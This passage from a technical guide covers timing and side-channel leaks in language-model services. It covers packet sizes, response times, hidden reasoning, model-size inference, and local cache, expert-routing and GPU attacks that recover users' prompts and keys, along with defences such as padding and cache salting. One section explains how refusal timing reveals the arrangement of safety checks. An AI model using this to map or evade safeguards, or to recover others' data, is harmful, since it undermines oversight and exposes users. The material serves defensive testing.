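No realistic test can prove high precision for a very rare topic. If one conversation in 10,001 is on the topic and the classifier finds 20% of the on-topic conversations, confirming 90% precision would take more than 1.3 million unrelated conversations without a false alarm, by the earlier calculation for rare secrets. A smaller test can still compare services or measure the effect of a defence.

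### Test the defences against a retrained observer

To test a defence, the tester switches it on, records new traffic, and retrains the classifiers on it. An observer can open an account and collect defended traffic too, so testing only the old classifiers makes the defence look stronger than it is. Some of the evidence from Pouryousef and colleagues has this weakness. Adding instructions around each prompt cut the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%, but they tested fingerprints learned from the original prompts. An observer who trained on modified prompts would probably do better.

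Padding adds meaningless bytes to each packet, batching holds tokens back and sends several together, and packet injection adds fake packets to the stream. Wei and colleagues measured how often an observer could still identify one of 50 questions. McDonald and Bar Or measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Without it | With it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
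| Up to 48 random bytes per packet (REST) | 100% | 27% | Token data grows 5 to 8 times |
| Every packet padded to 1,024 bytes | Up to 100% | 2% (guessing) | Token data grows 230 times |
| Tokens from 20 model runs sent together (REST) | 100% | 52% | Text appears in large, delayed pieces |
| Random padding on Azure | 97.5% AUPRC | 92.9% AUPRC | More data per packet |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% AUPRC | 94.8% AUPRC | Less smooth text |
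| Packet injection | 98.1% AUPRC | 93.3% AUPRC | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

Padding enlarges each packet by less than 230-fold because that figure leaves out the formatting around each token. If a one-token packet already carries 150 bytes of formatting, as Carlini and Nasr found with Claude, padding the text to 1,024 bytes makes the packet about 7.6 times as large.

Batching helped GPT-4o mini unusually little. For most of the other models in the simulation, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk. But batching doesn't reliably protect real services. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models sent 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still reached an AUPRC of 99%.

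Packet injection, unlike padding, disturbs the timing, but only slightly in McDonald and Bar Or's tests. With timing alone, AUPRC fell from 83.6% to 75.9% for GPT-4.1 nano on Azure and from 82.2% to 81.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Sending messages at a constant rate removes the timing pattern. Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at fixed intervals, or an empty message when no token is ready. With a message every 10 ms, they found almost no added delay but 50 to 300% more traffic. With a message every 80 ms, the extra traffic fell below 10%, and each token arrived 4 to 13 ms later.

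The interval has to suit the model's speed. One token every 80 ms is 12.5 tokens per second, so a model that generates 50 per second would take four times as long to deliver its answer unless each message carried several tokens. The messages also need to be the same size, or the observer could pick out the empty ones. Even then, the observer can estimate the answer's length from when the stream ends, unless the service keeps sending empty messages.

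### What providers have deployed

After Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length leak, Cloudflare's AI services began adding random text to each streamed piece to disguise the piece's length. McDonald and Bar Or contacted providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply.

According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI and Azure add a field called "obfuscation" with random text of varying length, and Mistral's new parameter "p" has a similar effect. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too small to matter in practice. In its experiment, the defence lowered a classifier's AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. This supports Microsoft's judgement only weakly, because the same type of classifier scored 91.3% for the same model in the main study, without the defence. The difference between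 the two scores without the defence is larger than the defence's measured effect. A tester should also repeat the timing-only test on any service that relies on random text.

A model provider's defences may not protect people who use another company's chatbot built on its API. In their 2025 survey of seven common set-ups, Zhang and colleagues found strong protection in only one, the providers' own chatbots for GPT, Claude and Gemini, which combined tokens and padded the packets to a large size. Many other companies build a chatbot on a provider's API and stream the answer to the user one token at a time. The company's server removes the provider's padding, so an observer of the user's connection can again see the length of every token. On a chatbot built this way with GPT, an observer could identify which of ten medical topics was being discussed 92% of the time, compared with 73% on the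 API itself.

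## Test what total response time reveals about the answer and the model

When a service doesn't stream its answers, an observer has only the total time to work with. As a first approximation,

total time ≈ fixed delay + (prompt tokens × prefill cost) + (output tokens × decode cost).

Total response time is a fixed delay for the network, the queue and any safety checks, plus the time to process each prompt token (prefill) and generate each output token (decode). Decode usually takes far longer per token than prefill. If a server spends 0.1 ms on each prompt token and 20 ms on each output token, one extra output token delays the answer as much as 200 extra prompt tokens. A secret that changes the length of the answer therefore tends to affect the total time.

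### Two labels of different length

Suppose a clinic's software asks a model to sort patients' messages. The model answers either "routine", which is one token, or a longer label for possible emergencies, which is nine. Every prompt has 500 tokens, each taking 0.1 ms to process, and the fixed delay averages 200 ms. The table shows how the gap between the two labels' response times grows as decoding slows down.

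| Decode cost per token | Average time for "routine" | Average time for an emergency | Gap | Correct guesses from one timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 260 ms | 340 ms | 80 ms | 66% |
| 50 ms | 300 ms | 700 ms | 400 ms | 98% |
| 500 ms | 750 ms | 4,750 ms | 4,000 ms | Nearly 100% |

The last column assumes that both labels are equally common and that response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 ms. Response times may well vary more on a slow machine, but a gap of four seconds is large enough to tell the labels apart even with much more variation.

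Token counts are worth comparing before timing anything, because most services report them and network noise doesn't affect them. If the counts differ between labels, the next step is to check whether total time differs too. An easy fix in this example is to have the model return "A" or "B" and have the clinic's software turn the letter into a label on the user's device. If the clinic's server sent the full label instead, the size of the reply would still reveal it.

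### What answer length revealed about language and classification

*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) was the first study of this leak in language models. Its observer is on the network and knows what the application does, but sees only the lengths of the encrypted request and reply and the time between them.

They first tried to identify the language a user was translating text into. This works because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from fragments that are frequent in its training text. A common English word may therefore be a single token, while a word in a less common language breaks into several. Tokenizers designed mainly for English can need up to 13 times as many tokens for text in some languages, so the model takes more decode steps to write the same content.

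The observer can't see the number of tokens, so they divide the reply's length in bytes by the response time to roughly estimate bytes per token. They also divide the reply's length by the request's length. The researchers built a profile of both quantities from 1,000 translations into each language, then matched each simulated user to the closest profile. With the client in Ohio and the server in Oregon, and 9 to 12 possible languages, average precision was 83.2% for the model Tower, 75.8% for M2M100 and 81.3% for MBart50. Precision was 100% for Chinese and Russian on all three models, but only 34% for Portuguese on MBart50.

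The paper summarises these averages as more than 75%, but each guess used 50 requests from one user, all translated into the same language. With a single request, precision on Tower was 48%, even though the observer in that test knew the exact token counts. The ratio of reply length to request length alone gave about 70%, so token counts or timing added only about 12 percentage points. The server also handled one request at a time, which removed the noise from other users.

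The second experiment covered 12 tasks in which a model chose one of two classes and then explained its choice. Models often write longer explanations for one class. Gemma 2, for example, wrote more when it judged two arguments "not similar" than when it judged them "similar". The observer learned a threshold of the form

threshold = α × request length + β

from 200 labelled requests, and guessed the class from whether the answer was longer or shorter than the threshold.

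The headline precision of more than 70% depends on the worked examples in the application's prompt. When the examples explained both classes at equal length, average precision on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was 63 to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples exaggerated the model's own tendency to explain one class at greater length, precision rose to about 79% with exact token counts and 76% with timing.

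Response time was a less reliable guide to token count on a commercial service. The correlation between the two was at least 0.987 on the researchers' own machine but 0.370 for GPT-4o, where token count explained only about 14% of the variation in time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that speculative decoding, network congestion and other users' requests weakened the correlation. The time per token varied more than twofold, while network delay varied by about 30%. They sent a request of their own every minute and used the results to adjust for the server's current speed. They still identified the class 74.7% of the time over the internet, compared with 86.9% from exact token counts. A tester should therefore try this correction before concluding that a busy service is safe.

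None of the three defences they propose is a complete solution:

- **Change the tokenizer** so that all languages need about the same number of tokens. This addresses the cause of the language leak, but usually means retraining the model from scratch, and the researchers did not test it.
- **Ask for explanations of fixed length.** Adding "60-word" to the instruction cut precision on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but did nothing for Gemma 2, where it went from 79.3% to 80.3%.
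- **Delay and pad every answer to match the longest.** The average slowdown was about 93% for Tower, whose tokenizer is poor at Korean, and about 13% for the other two models. Matching reply lengths as well would add 67% more data for Tower and 108% for the others.

An application owner can also choose worked examples that give longer explanations for the class the model normally explains more briefly. On Gemma 2, this lowered average precision to 55%, though precision on one task stayed at 75%. The right examples depend on the model, so the owner should repeat the test after every model update.

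These models are all old, but the leak comes from generating text one token after another, which current models still do. Later research has found other ways to use it. McDonald and Bar Or used the pattern of packets in a streamed answer instead of total time, and Song and colleagues used another program on the same machine to estimate answer length.

### Hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning adds a term to the formula:

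total time ≈ fixed delay + (prompt tokens × prefill cost) + (hidden tokens + visible tokens) × decode cost.

If a secret in the prompt makes the model reason longer, the total response time could reveal something about the secret even when the answer contains nothing sensitive.

Private data can appear in a model's reasoning. In tests described in *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), researchers told models to replace private details with placeholders, but the reasoning still contained at least one real detail in 19 to 78% of cases, depending on the model. The study did not measure time, though, and a model can mention a secret without reasoning for longer because of it. No published study seems to have directly measured whether hidden reasoning time reveals a secret in the prompt, so this leak is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

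A tester can check for it with planted secrets. For example, two versions of an invented patient record could differ only in the diagnosis, with both diagnoses the same number of tokens long. The tester then asks a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on the diagnosis, such as the date of the next appointment, and compares the response times. The reasoning setting and the length of the visible answer should stay the same, along with the usual settings. Repeated runs of one version can serve as the negative control.

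The tester should also record the number of hidden reasoning tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that most large providers hide the full reasoning but charge for it, and gives an example where the usage data listed 2,624 reasoning tokens. If the count differs between diagnoses but the time doesn't, the secret affects the reasoning and other delays are masking its effect on the time. If the time differs but the count doesn't, the tester should look for another cause, such as routing or caching.

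Reasoning length can vary a lot between runs of the same prompt, so a small test may miss a real effect. Suppose one diagnosis adds 150 hidden tokens on average, and the standard deviation between runs is 600 tokens. At 20 ms per token, the average difference is three seconds, but that is only a quarter of the standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.25). By the earlier formula, the tester needs about 340 runs of each version for 90% power at the 5% level.

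### Refusals from different layers

A hosted model may have a check on the prompt, its own training to refuse, and a check on the answer. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the total delay with external checks as

total delay = prompt check + model + answer check + 2 × network delay.

When one layer stops a request, the later layers don't process it. The three kinds of refusal take very different times if we assume, for illustration, 100 ms for the network and other fixed delays, 50 ms for each check, 300 ms for prefill and 20 ms per output token.

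| What stops the request | Work done before the refusal | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | One check | 150 ms |
| The model itself, in 40 tokens | Both checks, prefill and 40 tokens | 1,300 ms |
| Answer check, after 400 tokens | Both checks, prefill and 400 tokens | 8,500 ms |

Most of the difference comes from the work a refusal skips, so even a fast check can leave a large gap. The check's speed matters more when only some prompts go through an extra check. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a safety model that reasons before its verdict took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for one that does not. If a service sent only suspicious prompts to the slower model, those prompts would take about 0.6 seconds longer, even when the model allowed them.

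Khatri and colleagues quote delays of 4 to 1,430 ms from different safety models. The upper figure is doubtful because its source, *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), gives 1,430 ms for IBM's Granite Guardian in its discussion but 125 ms in its table. The table runs from 4 ms for two small classifiers to 317 ms for GPT-5 nano, and its figures for cloud services include network delay.

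Newer designs don't necessarily remove the signal. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a safety model with a median delay of 19 to 25 ms, although the slowest tenth of its checks took at least 57 to 61 ms. The model always writes a single token, "allow" or "block", so the verdict doesn't change the number of decode steps. Khatri and colleagues read the main model's internal state with a small classifier that runs alongside generation. It takes less than 1 ms and adds almost no delay, but if it stops an answer early, observers can still infer from the shorter total time that something happened. In *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a filter for AI browser agents takes well under a millisecond on the user's device, while the next stage, in the cloud, averages 288 ms.

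Someone trying to get around the safeguards could use such differences to learn how they are arranged. The operator can best test for these differences because it can find out which layer stopped each request. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how to identify that layer exactly when a prompt check returns a fixed refusal without calling the model. The operator counts responses that match the fixed text exactly as blocks by the check, and uses a separate classifier to find the model's own refusals.

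The operator can then send a fixed set of approved test prompts, matched for length, and record the response times at the client. It should compare every pair of outcomes, including allowed prompts that went through an extra check, and report the AUROC for each pair. If the prompt check's refusals can be identified by their timing, the service can delay them until the model's own refusals would normally arrive. That adds 1,150 ms in the example above and affects only people whose requests the check blocks. Both kinds of refusal should also use the same wording, since matching their times achieves little if the text differs. Late blocks by the answer check are harder to disguise, because the model has already been writing for several seconds.

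### Estimating a hidden model's size

The same measurements can also give information about the model. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, a method for estimating three properties that companies often keep secret: the model's depth (number of layers), hidden dimension (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and total number of parameters.

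Timing provides the depth. The simple formula treats prefill time as proportional to prompt length, but in long prompts the attention calculation, which compares each token with the earlier ones, becomes the largest cost. Its work grows with the square of the length. Ellis and colleagues therefore use

*T* ≈ α + β*L*ℓ²*d*,

where *T* is the time to first token, *L* the depth, ℓ the number of prompt tokens and *d* the hidden dimension. They time open models whose design is known to find α and β. Then they time the hidden model at several prompt lengths and solve for *L*. If its time rises 1.5 times as steeply with ℓ² as that of a 32-layer model with the same hidden dimension, the estimate is 48 layers.

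The researchers planned 24 prompt lengths for each model and sent 100 requests at each length, with one-token answers. They removed extreme values, averaged the remaining times, and used only the longer prompts for the fit. On a service with prompt caching, a tester would need new random text for every request, or cache hits would hide the prefill time.

Timing alone gives only the product of depth and hidden dimension. NightVision estimates the hidden dimension separately, from the probabilities that some services report for each token they generate. This stage uses a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, compared with 10 million for the timing stage. Any error in the hidden dimension also affects the depth estimate, so if the hidden dimension estimate is 23% too low, the depth estimate is 30% too high. A provider that doesn't report token probabilities prevents NightVision from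 estimating the hidden dimension this way.

The parameter count follows from the other two numbers. With the standard proportions that Ellis and colleagues assume, and leaving out a negligible term, their formula becomes

parameters ≈ 2*Vd* + 13*Ld*²,

where *V* is the number of different tokens the model knows. For Llama-3.1-8B, with *V* = 128,256, *d* = 4,096 and *L* = 32, this gives 8.03 billion, which is the model's actual size.

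The main evaluation covered 32 open models from the Qwen, Granite, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families, with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The average error in the hidden dimension was 23%. For models with at least three billion parameters, the average errors in depth and parameter count were about 50%, even with the true hidden dimension supplied. Some results were much better, such as 16% for depth and 14% for parameter count on Qwen2.5-7B. An error of 50% means an eight-billion-parameter model might look like one with four or twelve billion. That is accurate enough to tell a small model from a very large one, but not to identify a particular model.

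The method fails when attention doesn't account for most of the response time. Errors often exceeded 100% for models below three billion parameters and were also large for two Granite models that accept at most 4,096 tokens. The Qwen3.5 models needed a separate fit because some of their layers use a kind of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to length.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, are also hard to size. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the formula with its standard proportions gives about 3.2 billion parameters. That is close to the 3.4 billion the model uses for each token, but only about a tenth of its 30.5 billion total. An observer who didn't know the model had this design could badly underestimate its total size.

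Ellis and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware with reasoning switched off, and did not test the method on a commercial service. The average error was about 50% when they moved between two types of NVIDIA GPU, but this relied on a correction that required timings from several models on each type. A commercial provider may also spread a model over many processors and process other users' requests alongside the tester's. The study is good evidence that timing reveals information about a model's size, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure the size of a leading commercial model this way.

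A yes-or-no question about the design can be much easier to answer. Gu and colleagues used cache timing to infer that an OpenAI embedding model was decoder-only. They also confirmed that the output changed when only the end of the prompt did, which ruled out a cache that returned an old result. Their conclusion still assumes that the model is a transformer. To hide the architecture, a provider can switch caching off or delay cache hits until they look like misses. The delay removes the faster response for users, but the provider still saves the computation.

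## Test models on local devices and shared hardware

People often run models on their own machines to keep their data private. This prevents network observers and a provider's other customers from timing the model, but other programs on the machine may still be able to. Customers who rent separate GPUs on the same server have a similar problem, because the GPUs share other hardware.

### Does slower hardware leak more?

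Prompt caching usually creates a larger timing difference on a slower machine, because the work that a cache hit skips takes longer there. In the early experiments of *Prompt Cache* (Gim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reusing cached text cut the time to first token by a factor of 1.5 to 10 on GPUs and 20 to 70 on CPUs. *Governing the KV Cache* reports that responses to cached prompts took 22% as long as responses to uncached ones with vLLM on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 9.3% as long with llama.cpp on Metal, Apple's system for running computations on a GPU.

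These ratios make the difference in risk look smaller than it is. If an uncached reply takes time *T*, a cache hit saves

(1 − ratio) × *T*,

which is 78% of *T* in the first case and 91% in the second. The shares are similar, so the size of the leak depends mostly on *T*. If the same prompt took 100 ms on the A100 and two seconds on the Mac, for example, a hit would save 78 ms on one and 1.8 seconds on the other. The two systems also ran different engines (the programs that run the model), so the ratios don't isolate the effect of the hardware.

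Testers should go by measured prefill time, not parameter count, because Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and how easily they could detect caching.

Some leaks get weaker when the model runs slowly. Song and colleagues tried to detect from a second GPU whether a model was active. They could detect a model with 1.5 billion parameters (AUROC 0.888), but one with seven billion parameters, which needed about 1.3 seconds per token, was almost undetectable (0.53). The larger model spread its data transfers over so much time that they barely disturbed the other GPU. The experiments on the small GB10 desktop chip showed that load also matters.

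### What a program on the same machine can time

Most operating systems let an ordinary program see how long a model on the same machine keeps the processor busy, which is the simplest thing the program can measure.

The program can also time its own memory reads. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache (unrelated to prompt caching). If the program and the model share a piece of data, a fast read suggests that the model has just used it. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) reports about 100 clock cycles for a read from the processor's cache and 370 for one from main memory. On a 3 GHz processor, the difference is 90 billionths of a second, which is far too small to measure over the internet, but a program on the same chip can measure it easily.

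Finally, the program can time its own work while it competes with the model for a shared part of the machine. (Power use and electromagnetic emissions can also give a local model away, but attacks that measure them are not timing attacks.)

### Image shape from processing time

Older vision-language models, which answer questions about images, shrink every image to the same square, so all images take about the same time to process. Many newer ones cut the image into a grid of patches that suits its shape and add a small version of the whole picture. With a grid of *m* by *n* patches, the model processes

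*m* × *n* + 1

patches in total. A portrait image with a 1 × 2 grid gives three patches, and a square image with a 2 × 2 grid gives five.

In March 2026, Hadad (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, measured the effect on two desktop processors, using llama.cpp.

| Processor | Portrait image | Square image | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-13700 | 49 s | 111 s | 62 s | 2.27 |
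| AMD Ryzen 9 7950X | 18 s | 29 s | 11 s | 1.61 |

On the Intel machine, the times for the two shapes didn't overlap, whether the system's caches were cold or warm. Square images also took about 60% longer than rectangular ones on Qwen2-VL, another model with variable grids. LLaVA 1.5, which resizes every image to the same square, showed almost no difference, so the variable grid is the likely cause. Processing five patches instead of three should take 1.67 times as long, which is close to the results for Qwen2-VL and the AMD processor. The paper doesn't explain why the ratio was larger on Intel.

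The times come from the engine's log, which another program couldn't normally read. But this stage took more than 95% of the total time, so a program that monitored processor activity should measure nearly the same difference. Hadad restricted the model to one processor core, so the difference would probably be much less than a minute on a laptop using all its cores.

Timing revealed the shape of an image but very little about its content. Four kinds of square image, including X-rays and documents, took between 107.4 and 110.5 seconds on average. Hadad built a classifier that identified four kinds of document and image with 84% accuracy, but it used the processor's count of cache misses as well as timing. On the AMD machine, those counts showed no difference between kinds of content. All the images were synthetic.

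The threat is also limited because Hadad assumes that the spying program runs under the victim's own user account, and on many desktop systems such a program could open the image file directly. The leak matters more if a sandbox or a separate account blocks access to the file. A tester can check for the leak by sending portrait and square images with the same question and comparing how long the processor stays busy.

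### Tokens from the processor's cache

A more serious attack recovers the text itself. To process a token, a model first looks up that token's row in a table, so anyone who knows which row it read knows the token. Engines often map the model file into memory instead of making a private copy, and the operating system then gives every program that maps the file the same physical data. A spying program can therefore remove a row from the processor's cache, wait briefly and time a read of that row. A fast read means the model used the row in the meantime.

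Gao, Hu and colleagues (*I Know What You Said*, 2025) used this method on five open models running in llama.cpp. During decode, the model looks up each new token after producing it, so the lookups occur in the same order as the answer's tokens. The steady pace of decode also helps filter out false readings, which come at random times. When the researchers reconstructed answers without the timing, character-level similarity to the real answers fell by 12.7%.

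Prompts are harder to recover than answers because prefill looks up their tokens almost simultaneously, which hides the order. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to put the tokens back in a likely order, using the recovered answer as a guide. Character-level similarity averaged 94.8% for answers and 82.7% for prompts, but the prompt result comes mainly from short prompts, with an average of 24 tokens. For a set of prompts averaging 180 to 209 tokens, similarity fell to 32 to 34%, although the reconstructions usually kept the general meaning. The reported success rate of over 99% is based on similarity of meaning, so a reconstruction can count as a success even if its wording is wrong.

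The attack worked on all ten engines that Gao and colleagues tested on a CPU, and on nine of the ten when a GPU did most of the computation. Those nine still looked up tokens on the CPU. The exception, Hugging Face Transformers, looked them up on the GPU, which the attack can't reach. Adding a GPU therefore doesn't protect a conversation unless the token lookup also runs on the GPU. These comparisons used only 20 samples, and all the processors were recent Intel models.

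Adiletta and Sunar used the same basic method but watched only about 200 tokens at a time. A longer list takes longer to check, and the model's other work may push a row out of the cache before the program returns to it. From a single observation, they recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text and 80 to 90% of an API key, a code that gives access to an online service. Keys are easier to recover because random strings of digits and letters use a smaller set of tokens than ordinary language.

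An attacker can't immediately use an incomplete key. The example key had 32 hexadecimal digits, so if five were missing and the attacker knew where, about a million (16⁵) possibilities would remain. A service that limits failed logins would stop the attacker from trying them all. But users often ask a model to revise code that contains a key, and each time the model repeats the key, the attacker gets another chance to recover the missing digits.

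Testers can find out whether a machine is exposed without building this attack. They can check whether an unprivileged account can open the model file, whether the engine maps that file, and whether the operating system merges identical memory pages from different programs. If an attacker's program can't share the model's data in any of these ways, this attack won't work.

### What the choice of experts reveals

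Mixture-of-experts models have another leak because the text determines which experts they use. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, each mixture-of-experts layer has 64 experts and sends each token to six of them. During prefill, an expert processes all its tokens together and takes longer when it has more. During decode, the model processes a single user's request one new token at a time, so an observer may be able to tell which six experts handled that token.

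*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects on a machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU. On the CPU, a test program shared a core with the model and repeatedly timed its own cache reads. The reads slowed in a recognisable pattern as each expert started and finished, which showed how long each expert had run. To see which experts handled a new token, the program pushed part of every expert out of main memory, then waited for the model to produce the token. The parts belonging to the experts that the model had used were then back in memory, so they were quick to read.

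The researchers used a similar method on the GPU to see which experts were active. They found out how many tokens each expert received by reading the GPU's performance counters instead, so that part was not a timing attack. They write that reading the counters doesn't require administrator rights, but Song and colleagues describe administrator-only access as the default. A tester should check the setting on the machine being tested.

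Ding and colleagues identified with 99.8% accuracy which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned, but these prompts were short and all followed a known template. With free text, accuracy was 56.5% for short prompts and 68.8% for longer ones, even when the researchers gave the classifier the exact number of tokens per expert. They also recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's answers on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. Running three competing jobs on the machine reduced the share of active experts they identified correctly from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU.

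The language models in the study had between 0.7 and 16.4 billion parameters and ran on a single CPU or GPU. Large services process many users' tokens together, which should make the attack much harder. If 32 tokens each went to six of 64 experts at random, the average share of experts in use would be

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 64)³² ≈ 96%.

An observer would see about 61 of the 64 experts active and learn little about any one token. Real models don't choose experts at random, so some information would remain, but it would come from all 32 users at once. Ding and colleagues left to future work the study of models spread over several devices.

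Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, asked how much an observer could learn from perfect knowledge of the experts. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model that picks four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to pick four experts from 32, so the choices for one token can carry at most

24 × log₂ 35,960 ≈ 363 bits.

The researchers estimate that the real limit is no more than 206 bits, since the model uses some combinations more than others. Much of this information reflects the context or repeats what other layers reveal, but identifying one token among the model's 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. A decoder that processed each token separately recovered 63.1% of tokens. Another, trained on 100 million tokens, processed 32-token passages as a whole and recovered 91.2%.

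Nuriyev and Kulp gave the decoder the expert choices and did not measure a side channel. Their data included separate choices for every token in a passage, whereas the program built by Ding and colleagues could measure only each expert's total during prefill. The result therefore matters most for the model's answers, or when someone hosts part of a model and can record its routing. Operators should protect logs of expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

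### A matrix unit that switches itself off

Recent Intel server processors contain a unit called AMX that speeds up the matrix multiplications in neural networks. When the unit is idle, the processor saves power by switching off parts of it in stages. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari et al., 2025) found that a multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles in the four deeper stages. A program on the same core can time one multiplication of its own. If the multiplication is fast, another program, probably the model, has used the unit recently.

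The researchers used this to tell which of two experts a model had chosen. They built the model themselves and trained it on 784 sentences. One expert had 24 layers, and the number of layers in the other varied.

| Difference between the experts | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% |
| 6 layers | 96% |
| 4 layers | 82% |
| 2 layers | 46% (no better than guessing) |

The "100% accuracy" in the paper's abstract therefore depends on having two experts of very different sizes. The experts within each model that Ding and colleagues tested are all the same size, so this attack would probably fail on those models. Kalyanapu and colleagues also list many popular AI libraries with code that might leak in this way, but they tested working attacks on only some of the code patterns.

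They had some success with a different secret, whether a text had been in a model's training data. Their test model could stop after 12 of its 24 layers if its confidence was already high, which happens more often with text it was trained on. They identified whether a text was in the training data correctly 81% of the time from the timing of the matrix unit. Most models run all their layers for every token, so this result doesn't apply to them directly.

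Fixing the processor's clock speed didn't remove the leak, and a gap of 9,000 cycles remained even at 800 MHz. Changing one power-saving setting varied the longest delay between 9,000 and 20,000 cycles. In June 2024, Lenovo released a firmware update that mitigates the most serious variants. A test report should therefore include the firmware version and power settings so that others can repeat the result.

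### Timing a model from another GPU

The cross-GPU attack that Song and colleagues described in November 2026 works because separate GPUs can share a memory controller, the circuit that manages access to the computer's main memory. In a test with artificial traffic, activity on the same controller added 336 nanoseconds (ns) to the spying program's reads, which normally took 845 ns, while activity on a different controller added 0.3 ns.

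A real model produced a much weaker signal, adding about 6 ns to reads of 872 ns. The researchers could still distinguish active periods from idle ones, with an AUROC of 0.888, by taking the median over half-second periods. That experiment covered only 20 requests.

About a third of the attempts to estimate answer length failed because the program couldn't detect where each request began and ended. The 0.99 correlation reported earlier applies to successful runs in which the researchers set the length of each answer. When they let the model stop by itself, within a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The program couldn't separate requests a second or less apart, so the method wouldn't work on a busy server.

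The attack on answer length also required other activity in main memory, which amplifies the signal, so on an otherwise idle machine the attacker had to generate that activity. With most models, using the timing to sort answers into short, medium and long worked no better than using a simple measure of how busy the machine was.

The most exposed systems use CPU offloading, which keeps part of the model in main memory because it doesn't fit on the GPU. Song and colleagues recovered answer lengths from offloaded models in both Transformers and SGLang. They suggest that the channel needs average traffic of more than about 2 gigabytes per second. That threshold comes from artificial traffic on a different machine, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model leaked at less than half that rate, so operators can't rely on it as a safe limit.

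### Access and defences

A tester can rule out many of these attacks by checking whether another program could get the access it needs.

| Leak | Access needed | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shape | Permission to see how busy the processor is | Process every image with the largest grid | Portrait images take 126% longer on the Intel machine |
| Tokens in the processor's cache | Permission to run code and read the model file | Load the file without mapping it | Loading performance drops 17%, and several copies use about 32% more memory |
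| Choice of experts | Software shared with the model, plus the same processor core or access to GPU counters | Separate the programs and restrict the counters | Not measured |
| State of the matrix unit | The same processor core | Keep the unit fully on | Up to 12% more power |
| Activity on another GPU | A GPU on the same memory controller | Put customers on separate controllers | Not measured |

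Resizing every image to the same square size also hides its shape and takes less time, but it gives the model less detail. Loading a model without mapping its file doesn't stop processes from sharing its memory if the operating system merges identical pages, so the tester should check that setting too.

### A test matrix for different hardware

The matrix below gives two conditions to compare for each factor. "Placement" refers to the program that does the timing.

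| Set-up | Engine | Cold or warm state | Clock speed | Placement | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU server | Model file mapped or copied | Matrix unit idle or just used | Fixed or automatic | Same core or another core | Idle or two other cores busy |
| Laptop | LM Studio or Ollama | First request or tenth | Battery or mains power | Same user account or another | Idle or on a video call |
| Edge device | Fixed or variable image grid | Just started or running for 30 minutes | Fixed or automatic | Inside or outside a sandbox | Idle or doing its usual work |
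| Single GPU | vLLM or llama.cpp | New or cached prompt | Fixed or automatic | On the CPU or the same GPU | One request or a full batch |
| Multi-GPU server | Model on one GPU or split over two | New or cached prompt | Fixed or automatic | Same memory controller or another | Other GPUs idle or busy |
| CPU-offloaded server | Transformers or SGLang | Model just loaded or already in use | Fixed or automatic | Same memory controller or another | Main memory idle or busy |

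Most testers need only the rows that match their own equipment. The test secret should be something the suspected leak could reveal. It can be a text planted from a second account for prompt caching, or the shape of an image for a vision model. On the last two set-ups, the tester can compare short answers with long ones.

Testing every combination of five factors with two conditions each would take 2⁵ = 32 tests per set-up. Testing the normal configuration and then changing one factor at a time takes six, but can miss a leak that appears only when two conditions occur together. The leak between GPUs, for example, revealed answer length only when transfers were sustained and main memory was busy. A seventh test should therefore combine the conditions that most favour an attacker, bringing the total for all six set-ups to 42.

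Fixed clock speeds and a dedicated core make a leak easier to find, but users rarely run models that way. If a leak has appeared only under these conditions, the tester should repeat the test with automatic clock speeds and the machine's ordinary workload before deciding how serious the leak is.

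## Choose a defence for shared caches and check that it works

If a test shows that customers can detect each other's cached prompts, the operator can give each trust domain its own cache, which prevents hits between domains. Other defences keep some sharing but try to stop it from revealing private text. The operator can share only text that seems harmless, cut off sharing that looks suspicious, delay cache hits so they look like misses, or add random delay to every reply.

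### Separate the caches with a salt

Cache salting separates customers by changing the labels that vLLM gives to cached blocks. The salt is an extra value that goes into the label of the first block:

label₁ = hash(salt, tokens₁)

labelₙ = hash(labelₙ₋₁, tokensₙ)

Two requests with the same text but different salts get different first labels. Every later label depends on the one before it, so neither request can reuse the other's cached text. Requests with the same salt still share a cache. According to *CacheSolidarity*, vLLM added this option after its timing leak was disclosed as a security vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570. The option is off by default, so all users share one cache unless the operator changes the setting.

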